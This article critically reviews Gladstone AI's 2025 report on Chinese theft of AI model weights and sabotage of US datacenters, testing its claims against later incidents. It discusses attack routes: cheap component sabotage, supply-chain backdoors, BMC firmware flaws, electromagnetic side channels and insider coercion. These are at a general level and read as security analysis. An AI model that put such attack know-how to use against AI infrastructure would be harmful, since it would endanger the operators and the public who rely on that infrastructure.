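# Gladstone AI's "America's Superintelligence Project": Chinese espionage and sabotage against US AI datacenters

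## The report and how it was researched

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) is a 62-page report on the security of the companies and facilities that develop the most capable AI in the United States. It was written by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who run Gladstone AI, a small firm that advises the US government on the security implications of AI. They wanted to know how the United States could build superintelligence, which they define as AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks, without China stealing it or disabling the equipment used to build it. They concluded that American datacenters and laboratories were, as of early 2025, far too weakly protected to prevent either.

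### Authors, publication and funding

Jeremie Harris is Gladstone's chief executive and Edouard Harris its chief technology officer. The brothers founded an AI company in 2016 that another firm later acquired. In GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, a 2024 interview, Jeremie Harris said that OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, had convinced them that AI was about to advance much faster and that the government needed to know. They have briefed US officials since 2021, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*. In 2024 they and a third author published a report for the State Department, written under a $250,000 contract. It drew on more than 200 interviews about the dangers of advanced AI and recommended, among other measures, that Congress outlaw training AI models with more than a set amount of computing power.

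Gladstone released the new report on 22 April 2025 in redacted form. Asterisks replace the withheld passages, and the authors randomised the length of each gap so that readers could not use it to guess the missing words. The authors told Billy Perrigo of TIME, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that the full version had circulated inside the Trump White House in the preceding weeks. The White House did not respond to TIME's request for comment, so the authors are the only source for this claim.

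It is less clear who paid for the work. The report names no funder. Its title page gives a date, the authors' names, an email address and the note about the redactions, whereas the 2024 report opened with a notice that its recommendations did not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government. Raw Story's *'Brutal gut-punch'* calls the 2025 report "government-sponsored", but it only retells Perrigo's earlier TIME article, which says that Gladstone consults for the government and names no sponsor. Raw Story most likely carried the sponsorship over from the 2024 report. Unless better evidence turns up, the 2025 report is best treated as Gladstone's own.

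### Why it appeared in 2025

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that soon became required reading among people in Washington who worked on AI. Aschenbrenner had been a researcher at OpenAI, which fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he wrote an internal memo criticising its security. In the essay he extrapolated from the growth of "effective compute" to argue that superintelligence could well arrive before the end of the decade. Effective compute combines the computing power behind AI models with improvements in the algorithms. He expected AI systems to take over AI research before then and speed it up. He also argued that once national security officials grasped the stakes, they would consider steps that then seemed outrageous, up to nationalising the research.

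Five months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Others made the same comparison with the wartime atomic bomb programme. In a memo addressed to the president, the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) called for "moonshot" programmes on the same model.

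In *Securing Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, Edouard Harris said that work on the report began in the wake of Aschenbrenner's essay. (The "12 months" of research that the brothers mention must be a round figure, since only ten months separate the essay from the report.) In their earlier State Department report, known as the *AI Action Plan* (2024), they had already warned that someone could steal frontier systems from American developers and turn them against the United States. In June 2024 Edouard Harris went further, telling The Washington Times (2024) that American advances were "being stolen on a routine basis" and that the country had no lead over China. The brothers therefore already believed that theft was happening when they began the new investigation, which examined how it might happen and added a second threat, sabotage.

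Harris and Harris mainly argue that a national superintelligence project would fail if it relied on existing facilities and on laboratories that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated. China could copy the technology as it neared completion, or cripple the datacenters it depends on with attacks that might cost as little as $20,000. They write that "there is no lead for us to lose" until the United States secures its laboratories.

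Perrigo found the report hawkish in tone but noted that it argues neither for nor against a superintelligence project. Edouard Harris likewise told The Cognitive Revolution that he and his brother were not sure a project would be the right decision, but thought somebody should work through the practicalities before a government launched one in a hurry. The brothers do, however, want much stronger security whether or not there is a project, and they want construction of secure facilities to start at once. They also assume that the United States is in a race with China.

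### Datacenters, weights and two kinds of attack

An AI datacenter is a building, or a group of buildings, full of specialised chips for training and running AI models. The chips need fast network links between them, a large and steady supply of electricity, and cooling. According to the figures Harris and Harris use, one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 1,340 watts in its usual server, and cooling and other overheads add between a tenth and a third. A hundred thousand of them therefore need roughly 150 to 175 megawatts. The electricity arrives through substations and transformers, with generators and batteries as backup. Because the chips can't run without power and cooling, an attacker who destroys that equipment can stop the work without touching a processor.

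Some datacenters belong to hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that run computing facilities on the largest scale. Others belong to colocation providers, which rent space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own machines.

Training a model produces a set of weights, the billions or more of numbers that are adjusted until the model performs well. Training can cost enormous sums, but the finished weights are a computer file, and anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. Harris and Harris point out that Russia, which they think lacks the hardware and talent to train a frontier model, may have enough computing capacity to run a stolen one. Because running a model takes chips, they think a victim with far more of them could keep some advantage after a theft, by running more copies or letting the model work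 longer on each problem. But the victim's lead in the underlying model would vanish, and the thief could even pull ahead, because it would have the victim's discoveries as well as its own, along with the money it had not spent on training.

Theft, in the report's sense, covers the weights and the research behind them: code, training methods and ideas that make training cheaper. A successful theft leaves the facility running and the owner unaware. Sabotage, which the report often calls by the military term "denial", disables or damages a facility. It ranges from malicious code in a control system to a drone strike. The two threats call for different defences. For example, cutting a computer network off from the internet makes its contents harder to steal but does not protect a transformer outside the building.

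Harris and Harris nevertheless argue that in a race the two are hard to separate. If an adversary destroys the only datacenter secure enough to protect the weights, the owner must either stop work and fall behind or move to a less secure site where the weights are easier to steal. The argument depends on there being a race, as they concede in a footnote credited to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. If each country only wants to stop the other from reaching superintelligence, the owner of a wrecked datacenter can keep a copy of the weights somewhere safe and wait.

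"America's Superintelligence Project" also describes a scenario, based on conversations with national security professionals, for how an adversary might combine espionage and sabotage. In this scenario, an American company comes noticeably close to superintelligence. China, which has been watching, copies what it needs to reproduce the work. It then sabotages the company's remaining effort in a way that looks accidental or that it can deny, and passes the stolen technology to Chinese companies to finish. The scenario does not require China to be ahead beforehand.

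RAND, an American research organisation, set out a common yardstick for security against theft in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The yardstick has five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker that the defences should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
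| SL4 | The leading state cyber agencies, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies, in operations they give top priority |

Harris and Harris think superintelligence would almost certainly need SL5, which involves storing weights on a completely isolated network, disabling most communication at the hardware level, inspecting devices routinely and formally verifying key components (proving mathematically that a design behaves as specified). They also think the scale is incomplete. It covers only the theft of weights, so a facility could reach SL5 and still be easy to disable. It also omits some problems that arise when a company spreads one training run across several distant sites. Intelligence officials told them that the line between SL3 and SL4 is less clear in practice than on paper, because states often train or support criminal groups, which then use methods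 that most analysts would expect only from a government.

### Interviews and a site visit

Harris and Harris researched the report mainly by interviewing more than 100 specialists, including researchers and executives at leading AI companies, former intelligence officers and state hackers, datacenter builders, constitutional lawyers and experts on export controls. They also visited dozens of congressional offices to learn what politicians would currently accept. Nearly all the interviewees appear anonymously, under descriptions such as "former special forces operator".

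In November 2024 the brothers visited a datacenter with intelligence professionals and former members of Tier 1 units, the most selective in the US military. Jeremie Harris gave SEAL Team Six and Delta Force as examples of such units on The Cognitive Revolution. The group asked what would happen if someone interfered with particular pieces of equipment. They also asked who had made the fire alarms, which company had built the datacenter and where the minerals in the chips had been processed, and they questioned the site's head of security. The authors later spoke to people responsible for security at datacenters that hyperscalers own and operate.

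The site's identity is secret, and its type is uncertain. Perrigo writes that a top US technology company operated it. The redacted text says only that it contained hyperscaler AI clusters, which would also be true of a colocation site with a hyperscaler as a tenant. The difference matters a little because, according to "America's Superintelligence Project", security practices vary widely between datacenters.

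A visit like this is a good way to learn how an experienced attacker sees a building. People who have planned operations against similar facilities notice things that the staff, who worry about intruders and hackers, may never have considered. If such a person identifies a vulnerable component and the site's head of security confirms that replacing it would take months, that is decent evidence of a real weakness at that site. But the report describes no test of the attack, so the attack's cost and chance of success are estimates.

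One building is not enough to show how common the weakness is. Somebody would have to inspect datacenters with different owners and of different ages, and report how many had the flaw. The large number of interviews helps less than it might, because the authors seldom say how many people they asked about a given point or how many disagreed. One exception is a footnote on the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, where they say they consulted 12 researchers.

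An outsider cannot tell whether an anonymous source saw something firsthand or heard about it from a colleague, and several people repeating a story may all have it from the same source. Jeremie Harris described the relevant specialists on The Cognitive Revolution as an extremely small and tightly networked community, so agreement among them is weaker confirmation than agreement among strangers would be. The interviewees from AI companies may also be unrepresentative, since employees unhappy about security have the most reason to speak to investigators known for publishing such complaints. The report does include some dissent, such as that of OpenAI staff who rejected a former colleague's criticism of the company's board.

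There were sound reasons for the secrecy. Some AI company employees begged the brothers not to reveal that they had talked, and the people who pointed out the physical weaknesses asked them to withhold details that an attacker could use. But the redacted passages are the ones an independent engineer would need to check the most striking claims. Edouard Harris said that one reason to publish was to let specialists point out what they knew was wrong. They can do that for the claims about supply chains and chips, but much less for the claims about attacks.

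In his headline, Perrigo calls "every" AI datacenter vulnerable, which this research can't establish. The authors describe inspecting only one, in November 2024, and supplement that with interviews, though their introduction mentions visiting "data centers". The headline has some support from Edouard Harris, who told The Cognitive Revolution that the weaknesses were "universal, basically". He could be right, since datacenters buy much of the same equipment from the same few manufacturers, and a flaw in a standard component would be present wherever operators had installed it without extra protection. The authors have redacted which component has this flaw, so readers can't tell whether it is that widespread.

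## What the site visit and interviews found

### The $20,000 attack

During the November 2024 visit, a special forces operator picked out a key component of the datacenter and estimated that an attacker could destroy it "for under 20k". The group asked the site's security lead how long it would take to get the facility back online. "A year? Six months at least," he replied. Harris and Harris combined the two estimates into their best-known claim, that an attacker with $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for more than six months.

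The operator had run similar operations, so he was well placed to price the equipment. But his estimate assumed the attacker had "all the necessary component parts", and it may leave out the cost of people, planning and reconnaissance. The security lead knew his own building, but the recovery time depends largely on how fast a manufacturer can deliver a replacement. Many critical components were on back order for years. "America's Superintelligence Project" acknowledges that the government could use special powers to shorten the wait.

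The $30,000 figure comes from a footnote to an operator's description of wrecking a datacenter component. The report presents this as an additional weakness, so the range may combine estimates for two different attacks. On The Cognitive Revolution, Edouard Harris recalled an operator who could think of "1 or 2 ops" that would each stop the site for about a year. The transcript gives their cost as "$30", presumably a slip for $30,000. In the same conversation, Jeremie Harris valued the facility at $10 billion, five times the report's figure.

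A $2 billion facility is worth 100,000 times the cost of a $20,000 attack. If the attack costs $30,000, the ratio falls to about 67,000, and with the podcast's figures it rises to about 333,000. These ratios all overstate the financial damage, because the attack would destroy a component and leave most of the facility intact. If the equipment has a useful life of five years, six idle months would waste a tenth of its value, or $200 million, which is still 10,000 times the cost of the attack. In a race between countries, the lost time might matter more than the money.

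One operator told the brothers that simple add-ons would block the lowest-cost versions of the attack, and they put the price at a few hundred thousand dollars. If the price is $300,000, that is 15 times the attacker's budget but only 0.015% of the cost of a $2 billion datacenter. The add-ons would not stop an attacker with more money or better weapons, but the brothers hope that a more elaborate attack would be easier to trace, so that the United States could credibly threaten to retaliate.

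According to Harris and Harris, nobody had dealt with this problem, though it was cheap to fix, because datacenter operators mostly take their security requirements from customer contracts, and none of the widely cited assessments the authors knew of covered this threat.

### Chinese parts and Taiwanese chips

A country that makes a datacenter's equipment may be able to sabotage the datacenter without breaking in. Datacenter builders and operators told Harris and Harris that they depended heavily on Chinese manufacturers and that some components had no supplier outside China. "America's Superintelligence Project" adds that the "overwhelming majority" of transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that could serve as back doors for sabotage. It also mentions generators, backup power supplies and copper cables.

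The testimony is better evidence of American dependence on Chinese transformers than of sabotage, because builders and operators know who supplies them. If China stopped shipping transformers, American construction would slow down even if nobody had tampered with a single one. Sabotage through a back door requires somebody to have doctored particular equipment and to be able to trigger it later. "America's Superintelligence Project" states that Chinese-made transformers are known to have contained such electronics, but it does not identify any American AI datacenter with a doctored component.

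They also predict that China will quietly divert parts to its own datacenters and that deliveries to the United States will slow "mysteriously". This would be hard to confirm because, as they admit, the delays would look just like ordinary shortages.

Inspecting equipment on arrival would help, but the authors consider it inadequate against a country that controls much of the supply chain. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence was to control every step, from mining the minerals to installing the finished part. He was applying the standards of weapons of mass destruction programmes, which no commercial datacenter comes close to meeting.

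The authors' most detailed example is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small chip on a server's motherboard that monitors things like temperature, voltage and memory errors, even when the server is switched off. It communicates directly with the hardware and can read the firmware, the built-in code that connects the hardware to the operating system. An attacker who controls the BMC therefore works beneath the operating system, where the server's security software may not notice. The authors redact what such an attacker could do, which they attribute to a private communication with Seth Demsey, one of the few sources they name.

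Harris and Harris write that ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes 70% of the world's BMC chips, and that every server in Nvidia's DGX line contains one. (Jeremie Harris put the share at 80% on The Cognitive Revolution.) A flaw in ASPEED's chips could therefore affect much of the world's AI hardware. Since ASPEED isn't Chinese, China would have to infiltrate the company, tamper with shipments or find a flaw in the firmware to exploit its chips. Harris and Harris offer no evidence that it has, and write only that "we should expect" ASPEED to be a target already. They likewise call TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most AI chips, "likely heavily infiltrated", citing old lawsuits in which TSMC accused former employees of taking its technology to a Chinese rival.

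### Theft from the laboratories

A former OpenAI researcher gave the most specific testimony about theft, describing two security flaws at the company. One could give users access to the weights of its most valuable model. The other would have let any employee copy weights off the company's servers undetected. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, had discovered the second flaw and recorded it in internal documents and on Slack. The researcher said that security staff and management knew about both flaws and left them unfixed for months. He did not know whether anyone had fixed them since.

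The insider had worked at OpenAI, which should have a written record of at least the second flaw, so it could check much of his story. But he seems to have learned about that flaw from others. Jeremie Harris gave a slightly different version on The Cognitive Revolution, in which the insider found both flaws by "digging around".

The researcher's account contains no sign that anyone used the flaws to steal a model. Harris and Harris argue that if they had heard about the flaws, China probably had too. That is possible, but the researcher chose to confide in the brothers, and a spy would have needed another way to find out.

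OpenAI told Perrigo that it was not entirely clear what the claims referred to, but that they "appear outdated and don't reflect the current state of our security practices". A spokesperson added that a board committee oversaw the company's security programme. This is not a denial, because both accounts could be true if OpenAI left the flaws open for months and later repaired them.

Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, was more sympathetic to the report. He reminded Perrigo that criminal gangs had hacked their way to Nvidia's intellectual property and said that China's intelligence services were far more capable. He saw a "bad offense / defense mismatch" between Chinese attackers and American AI companies. His comments support the general claim that China could steal from these companies, but have no bearing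 on whether the particular flaws at OpenAI existed or whether anyone could disable a datacenter for $20,000.

The brothers also told Perrigo about two attacks that do not appear in the public version of the report. They had learned of them in conversations with national security officials and datacenter operators. In one, somebody attacked a leading American technology company's AI datacenter and stole intellectual property. In the other, an attack on a component at a similar datacenter failed, but it would have taken the whole site offline for months if it had succeeded. The failed attack is the closest their research comes to evidence that people are already attempting the kind of sabotage the operators described. But the published account includes no company names, dates or culprits, and no claim that China was responsible.

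The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, nevertheless recorded the story in its database of AI incidents as harm that had already happened. Its entry, *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* (2025), describes the report as documenting "actual past attacks" but adds no independent confirmation of what the brothers say they heard.

### Emissions from the machines

A side-channel attack extracts information from a machine's physical traces, such as its power use, sound or electromagnetic emissions. TEMPEST refers both to this kind of spying and to the standards for defending against it. A common objection is that these traces carry too little data for an attacker to steal a model's weights, although they might reveal the key needed to decrypt the weights.

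A rough calculation shows why. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up eight trillion bits. At 1,000 bits per second, an attacker would need about 250 years to copy it, but only a quarter of a second to copy a 256-bit key. To copy the weights in a month, the attacker would need about three million bits per second.

Harris and Harris nevertheless think it "plausible" that some hostile states can take weights directly in this way "under certain conditions". They redacted most of their reasons. The one indication they share is a live demonstration they watched of an attack that recovered the architecture of a small AI model from the power use of the hardware running it.

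Gladstone's team saw the demonstration themselves, so it is better evidence than a rumour. But a model's architecture is only the number of layers it has, their sizes and how they connect. An engineer could write it on a page or two, whereas even a small model can have millions of weights. The demonstration therefore gives little reason to think that an attacker could extract a frontier model's weights.

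### Spies and pressure on researchers

A thief may not need the model weights. Current and former researchers at frontier labs told Harris and Harris that a single algorithmic idea could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Securing the computers would not prevent that conversation, so security also depends a good deal on who works at the labs.

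"America's Superintelligence Project" describes all the frontier labs as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents or other secret access inside them. This is the assessment of a former defence official with long experience in counterintelligence, and the paper does not describe what he had seen at any particular lab. It then says "we should assume" that the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret at every American lab and has passed them all to Chinese companies, while admitting that it has no specific information about which companies. The conclusion states without qualification that the Chinese are "already spying on all our top labs".

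It makes sense to plan as if China knows everything, because designers of a secure facility should allow for the worst plausible case, even if some precautions prove unnecessary. But an assumption adopted for safety isn't evidence that the United States has no lead. Whether it has one depends on what China has actually stolen.

Some of the testimony concerns actual theft. A former senior intelligence official described non-public cases in which China had obtained unpublished Google research and made it widely available to university students. In the brothers' earlier investigation, lab insiders said that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher repeated a joke that their lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all its work. The joke is evidence of what the staff suspected. The Google cases would be much stronger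 evidence of theft if the official had seen the files.

The lack of an obvious Chinese copy also does not prove that nothing was stolen. In 2024 the brothers told The Washington Times about a lab's security official who had dismissed the possibility of Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work. They were right to object that spies have no reason to advertise what they take. Their own assumption about Chinese companies is easier to test. If those companies have every American secret, they should be lagging only because they lack something else, such as chips.

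According to Harris and Harris, China's Ministry of State Security recruits sources by threatening their relatives and property in China. Intelligence professionals said the ministry first targets a relative's healthcare or career and can go on to confiscate assets, imprison family members and intimidate people on American soil. Several former defence and intelligence officers said the ministry selects people by ethnicity and so also approaches Americans of Chinese descent, although public accounts tend to emphasise Chinese citizens.

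The authors illustrate this with a story that reached them through several people. During a power cut in Berkeley, Chinese students in a dormitory panicked because they could not make compulsory check-ins and feared that their families would suffer, for example that a mother's insulin might not arrive. The dormitory's resident assistant told counterintelligence staff, and a former national security executive told the brothers. The executive spoke of "operatives", but Edouard Harris told The Cognitive Revolution that they were "regular students" who weren't working on anything sensitive. If accurate, the story is alarming evidence of how closely China can watch its students abroad. It doesn't show that any of them spied, and it doesn't involve an AI lab.

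Harris and Harris don't say how many AI researchers China has approached or how many gave in. Without those figures, ethnicity is a poor guide to who is a spy. Even if China directed most of its pressure at ethnic Chinese researchers, nearly all of them could remain innocent. A policy of suspecting them would punish the people China was threatening. It would also overlook spies with other motives. Edouard Harris mentioned Klaus Fuchs, a German-born communist who stole Manhattan Project secrets for the Soviet Union out of conviction, despite the project's surveillance.

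On The Cognitive Revolution, Jeremie Harris acknowledged that the extreme form of this argument was the wartime internment of Japanese Americans, and said that the Chinese people were the greatest victims of their government's coercion. The host, Nathan Labenz, worried that a project that purged Chinese researchers, or kept staff on site and monitored their calls, would start to sound "a lot more like China".

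Such a project would also lose a lot of talent. A senior researcher at one frontier lab told the authors that well over half of its researchers were foreign-born and that a "pretty high portion" of lab employees were Chinese nationals. Seven of the first 11 researchers Meta named to its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article. The article also describes a study of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, which found that 87 were still doing research at such institutions.

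The United States is finding it harder to attract their successors. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which conducted that study, found signs that more of China's talented AI researchers were staying at home. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that the share of top AI researchers working in the United States fell from 46.4% in 2022 to 34.2% in 2025, while China's share rose from 27.1% to 40.6%. The United States still had 30 Chinese AI researchers for every person who had moved from the United States to China, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

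Researchers who leave take their knowledge with them. A Hoover Institution study of the people behind the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that the 80 who had ever had an American affiliation were the most cited group, and that most of them were now in China. This could be read as a warning against driving Chinese researchers out, or as a reason to worry about what they learn in America.

In the week Gladstone published its report, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a compromise in which the United States would recruit China's best AI researchers but direct them to "nonsensitive research areas" (Washington Times, 2025). This might work at a university, but it would be much harder at a frontier lab if colleagues really can pass on the lab's most valuable ideas in ten minutes.

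### Retrofitting existing datacenters

Harris and Harris say that "security can't be bolted on later", and Edouard Harris told Perrigo that the industry could end up with dozens of "stranded assets", datacenters that nobody could make secure enough. But the report also calls the cheapest sabotage attack easy to fix, asks the government to support experimental retrofits, and says that if superintelligence were close, there would be no choice but to retrofit key facilities urgently. These positions are mostly compatible because the retrofits are meant to protect against different threats.

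| Protection | What it would take | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Against the cheapest sabotage | Add-ons costing a few hundred thousand dollars | A special forces operator; the authors gave the price |
| SL4, against states' standard cyber operations | At least 1.5 to 2 years and a "massive investment" | An AI security expert who works with frontier labs |
| Against spying through emissions | Design changes, such as more space between servers and walls | The authors |
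| SL5, against top-priority state operations | Almost certainly new buildings | The same AI security expert, with support from several other specialists |

The expert's remark that moving from SL4 to SL5 would require new buildings suggests that at least some existing ones could reach SL4. Upgrading them would be slow, and work that began when the report came out would have finished in October 2026 at the earliest. "America's Superintelligence Project" says that several teams were studying whether existing buildings could be retrofitted to SL5, the highest level, and had preliminarily concluded that they couldn't. It doesn't name the teams or give their reasons.

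On The Cognitive Revolution, Edouard Harris gave the example of an attacker who plants malicious code that makes a server emit a readable radio signal, which an accomplice in the visitor area picks up through the wall. A few feet of empty space inside the wall would prevent this, but if the hall is too small, the owner has to knock it down and redesign it. The owner could presumably also remove the outermost servers and accept a smaller datacenter. Either fix would be expensive but possible.

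"Stranded" is probably too strong a word, because a datacenter unfit for superintelligence could still run ordinary AI products. Harris and Harris themselves defend the cost of new infrastructure by arguing that there would be plenty of demand for it even if AI never improved again. Their case for acting early is more persuasive, since widening a hall is much cheaper at the design stage than after construction. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also calls for attention to security now because operators are building at an unprecedented rate.

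## What incidents, experiments and supply data show

### The Google engineer

Harris and Harris list a former engineer's theft of Google's AI secrets among Chinese efforts to spy on American AI companies. The engineer, a Chinese national named Linwei Ding, joined Google in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing files three years later, when a young Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He took thousands of pages, including chip blueprints, about the hardware and software that Google's datacenters use to train large AI models. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

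In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions. Economic espionage requires that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit, and Chhabria found too little evidence of this. Nothing indicated that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that he meant to give officials the secrets. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria thought the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

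The theft convictions stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day, with nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

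The acquittal means only that prosecutors failed to show beyond reasonable doubt that Ding meant to help the Chinese government, which may still have had a part in the theft. But the case is now poor evidence of state espionage, though it better supports the report's complaint about insiders. If someone whose methods a judge considered feeble could take thousands of pages from Google, a trained spy could presumably take more. The case also differs from the report's account of how China recruits, because the judge described a man hoping to make money, not one trying to protect his family.

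### Stolen weights and copied answers

Ding took designs and software, not a finished model. The best recent source on what China has acquired more widely is Andrew Lohn's testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026). Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, described three main routes. China recruits researchers, sometimes by coercion. Chinese companies smuggle in American AI chips worth billions of dollars. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company have all accused China of using their models' outputs to train copies.

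This last method, called distillation, involves sending a model large numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. It can transfer much of the first model's ability without access to its weights. Stronger walls and isolated networks at a datacenter would not prevent distillation, because it relies on the access that companies sell to customers. Lohn was not certain that American law prohibits it.

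Lohn lists model weights among the things China may want to steal but cites no case in which it has stolen a frontier model's weights. Harris and Harris cite lab insiders who said such thefts were regular, but they don't name a model, give a date or describe an intrusion in technical detail, so outsiders can't confirm the claim.

The small number of public cases is weak evidence that weights are safe, because even an owner who notices a theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, and the public didn't learn of it until 2024. Lohn describes the incident-reporting requirements in California's and New York's new AI laws as generic.

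His estimate that Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the American leaders is more useful evidence. It is difficult to reconcile with the strongest version of the report's claim, that there is "no lead for us to lose", since a company with enough chips could run a stolen model at once. China might be keeping stolen models for its intelligence services, or its companies might be receiving research ideas that take months to use. But in either case the Americans would still lead in the models that people can buy.

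Lohn also thinks China's incentives have been mixed. It blocks American AI services and had not bought the American chips that Washington recently allowed it to buy. He expects the incentive to grow as models become more useful for hacking. His example is Anthropic's Mythos, which is good at finding software flaws and was not publicly available. He said China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do.

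### Strikes in the Gulf

In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting (Fortune (2026)). Iran was at war and its Revolutionary Guard openly claimed the attacks, so they are weak evidence of what a covert attack would cost. They do provide a real recovery time to compare with the security lead's guess of six months to a year.

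AWS warned at once that recovery would be "prolonged". At the end of April, it expected recovery in the Emirates to take several months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). In mid-September, more than six months after the strikes, the Bahrain region was still effectively offline. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS had also given up on recovering data held only in one of its three Emirati "availability zones", groups of datacenters meant to fail independently. AWS was still replacing damaged infrastructure and gave no reopening date.

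The security lead's estimate therefore looks reasonable for a serious physical attack. Bahrain is a poor comparison because cruise missiles hit the site again months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The Emirati sites are a better comparison, though the drones there damaged the buildings as well as the power supply. The operator in the report had in mind the loss of a single component, which might take less time to repair.

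Most AWS customers resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible. An AI company with a backup of its weights would still need somewhere else to run them, and an AWS partner told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is. Losing a site would do the most harm if it held a large share of a company's chips.

### Threats inside the United States

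Intelligence experts told Harris and Harris privately that adversaries were already carrying out "a significant amount of low grade sabotage" on American soil. Public accounts from 2026 mostly concern the danger from Americans who oppose datacenters. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a local project, and that the FBI had increased its contact with datacenter operators.

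It is hard to tell how large this danger is. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a police intelligence bulletin that it could not verify. The bulletin stated with "medium confidence" that datacenters in the Philadelphia region could face physical or cyber threats, but acknowledged a lack of specific information. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey in which 61% of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to datacenters, up from 40% in 2024. The survey measures concern, which news coverage could raise even if attacks did not increase.

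Some of these assessments identify the same weak points in datacenters as the special forces operators did. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* points out that a well-guarded datacenter may depend on an exposed substation, transmission line or cooling system. The add-ons the operators recommended might therefore be worth buying even if China never attempts such an attack.

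The stronger evidence that China prepares for sabotage comes from infrastructure other than datacenters. Joseph Lin, who runs a technology company, testified at the same hearing as Lohn. *Taking a Bigger Byte* (Lin, 2026) describes how Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, had kept long-term access to American critical infrastructure. Lin interprets this access as a way for China to keep the option of disrupting the country in a crisis, most likely through "selective paralysis" of the systems that American forces need.

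Such an attack could affect datacenters because they depend on the power grid. But Lin was describing preparations for a conflict such as a war over Taiwan. In the report's scenario, China sabotages an AI company in peacetime and makes the damage look accidental. Hidden access would help with both plans, but peacetime sabotage would risk provoking a war for a much less certain gain.

### Reading a model from its emissions

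Academic researchers have published results similar to the demonstration the brothers watched. In 2024 a team at North Carolina State University placed an electromagnetic probe on a Google Edge TPU, a chip for running AI on small devices, and recovered the architecture of the models on it with 99.91% accuracy. One of these models, ResNet-50, has about 25 million weights. Another group went further with an attack called BarraCUDA. They held a probe close to the chip in an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small single-board computer, and recovered actual weights.

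So weights can leak through emissions. Harris and Harris cite RAND for the objection that such signals carry too little data, and this objection still applies to frontier models. A model with a trillion weights is 40,000 times the size of ResNet-50. It would probably run on many chips at once, and their signals would overlap before they reached the other side of a wall. Attackers also tend to need many repeated measurements to work out one weight, so they recover the weights far more slowly than they record the signal.

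In both experiments the researchers had the device in front of them. An attack from outside a datacenter would be much harder, and an insider who could hold a probe against a server might find it easier to copy the files. A state could have better methods than universities publish, as the brothers suspect, but they would have to be several orders of magnitude better than those in these experiments and work from much farther away. Stealing a decryption key is a more realistic use of such an attack.

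### Firmware and transformers

Attackers have exploited a flaw in MegaRAC, firmware that many server manufacturers install on their baseboard management controllers. The flaw allowed an attacker to bypass the login and take control of a server remotely. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited in June 2025, two months after the report came out. The catalogue does not identify the attackers or their victims, so the entry is evidence that the danger is real but not that China was behind it.

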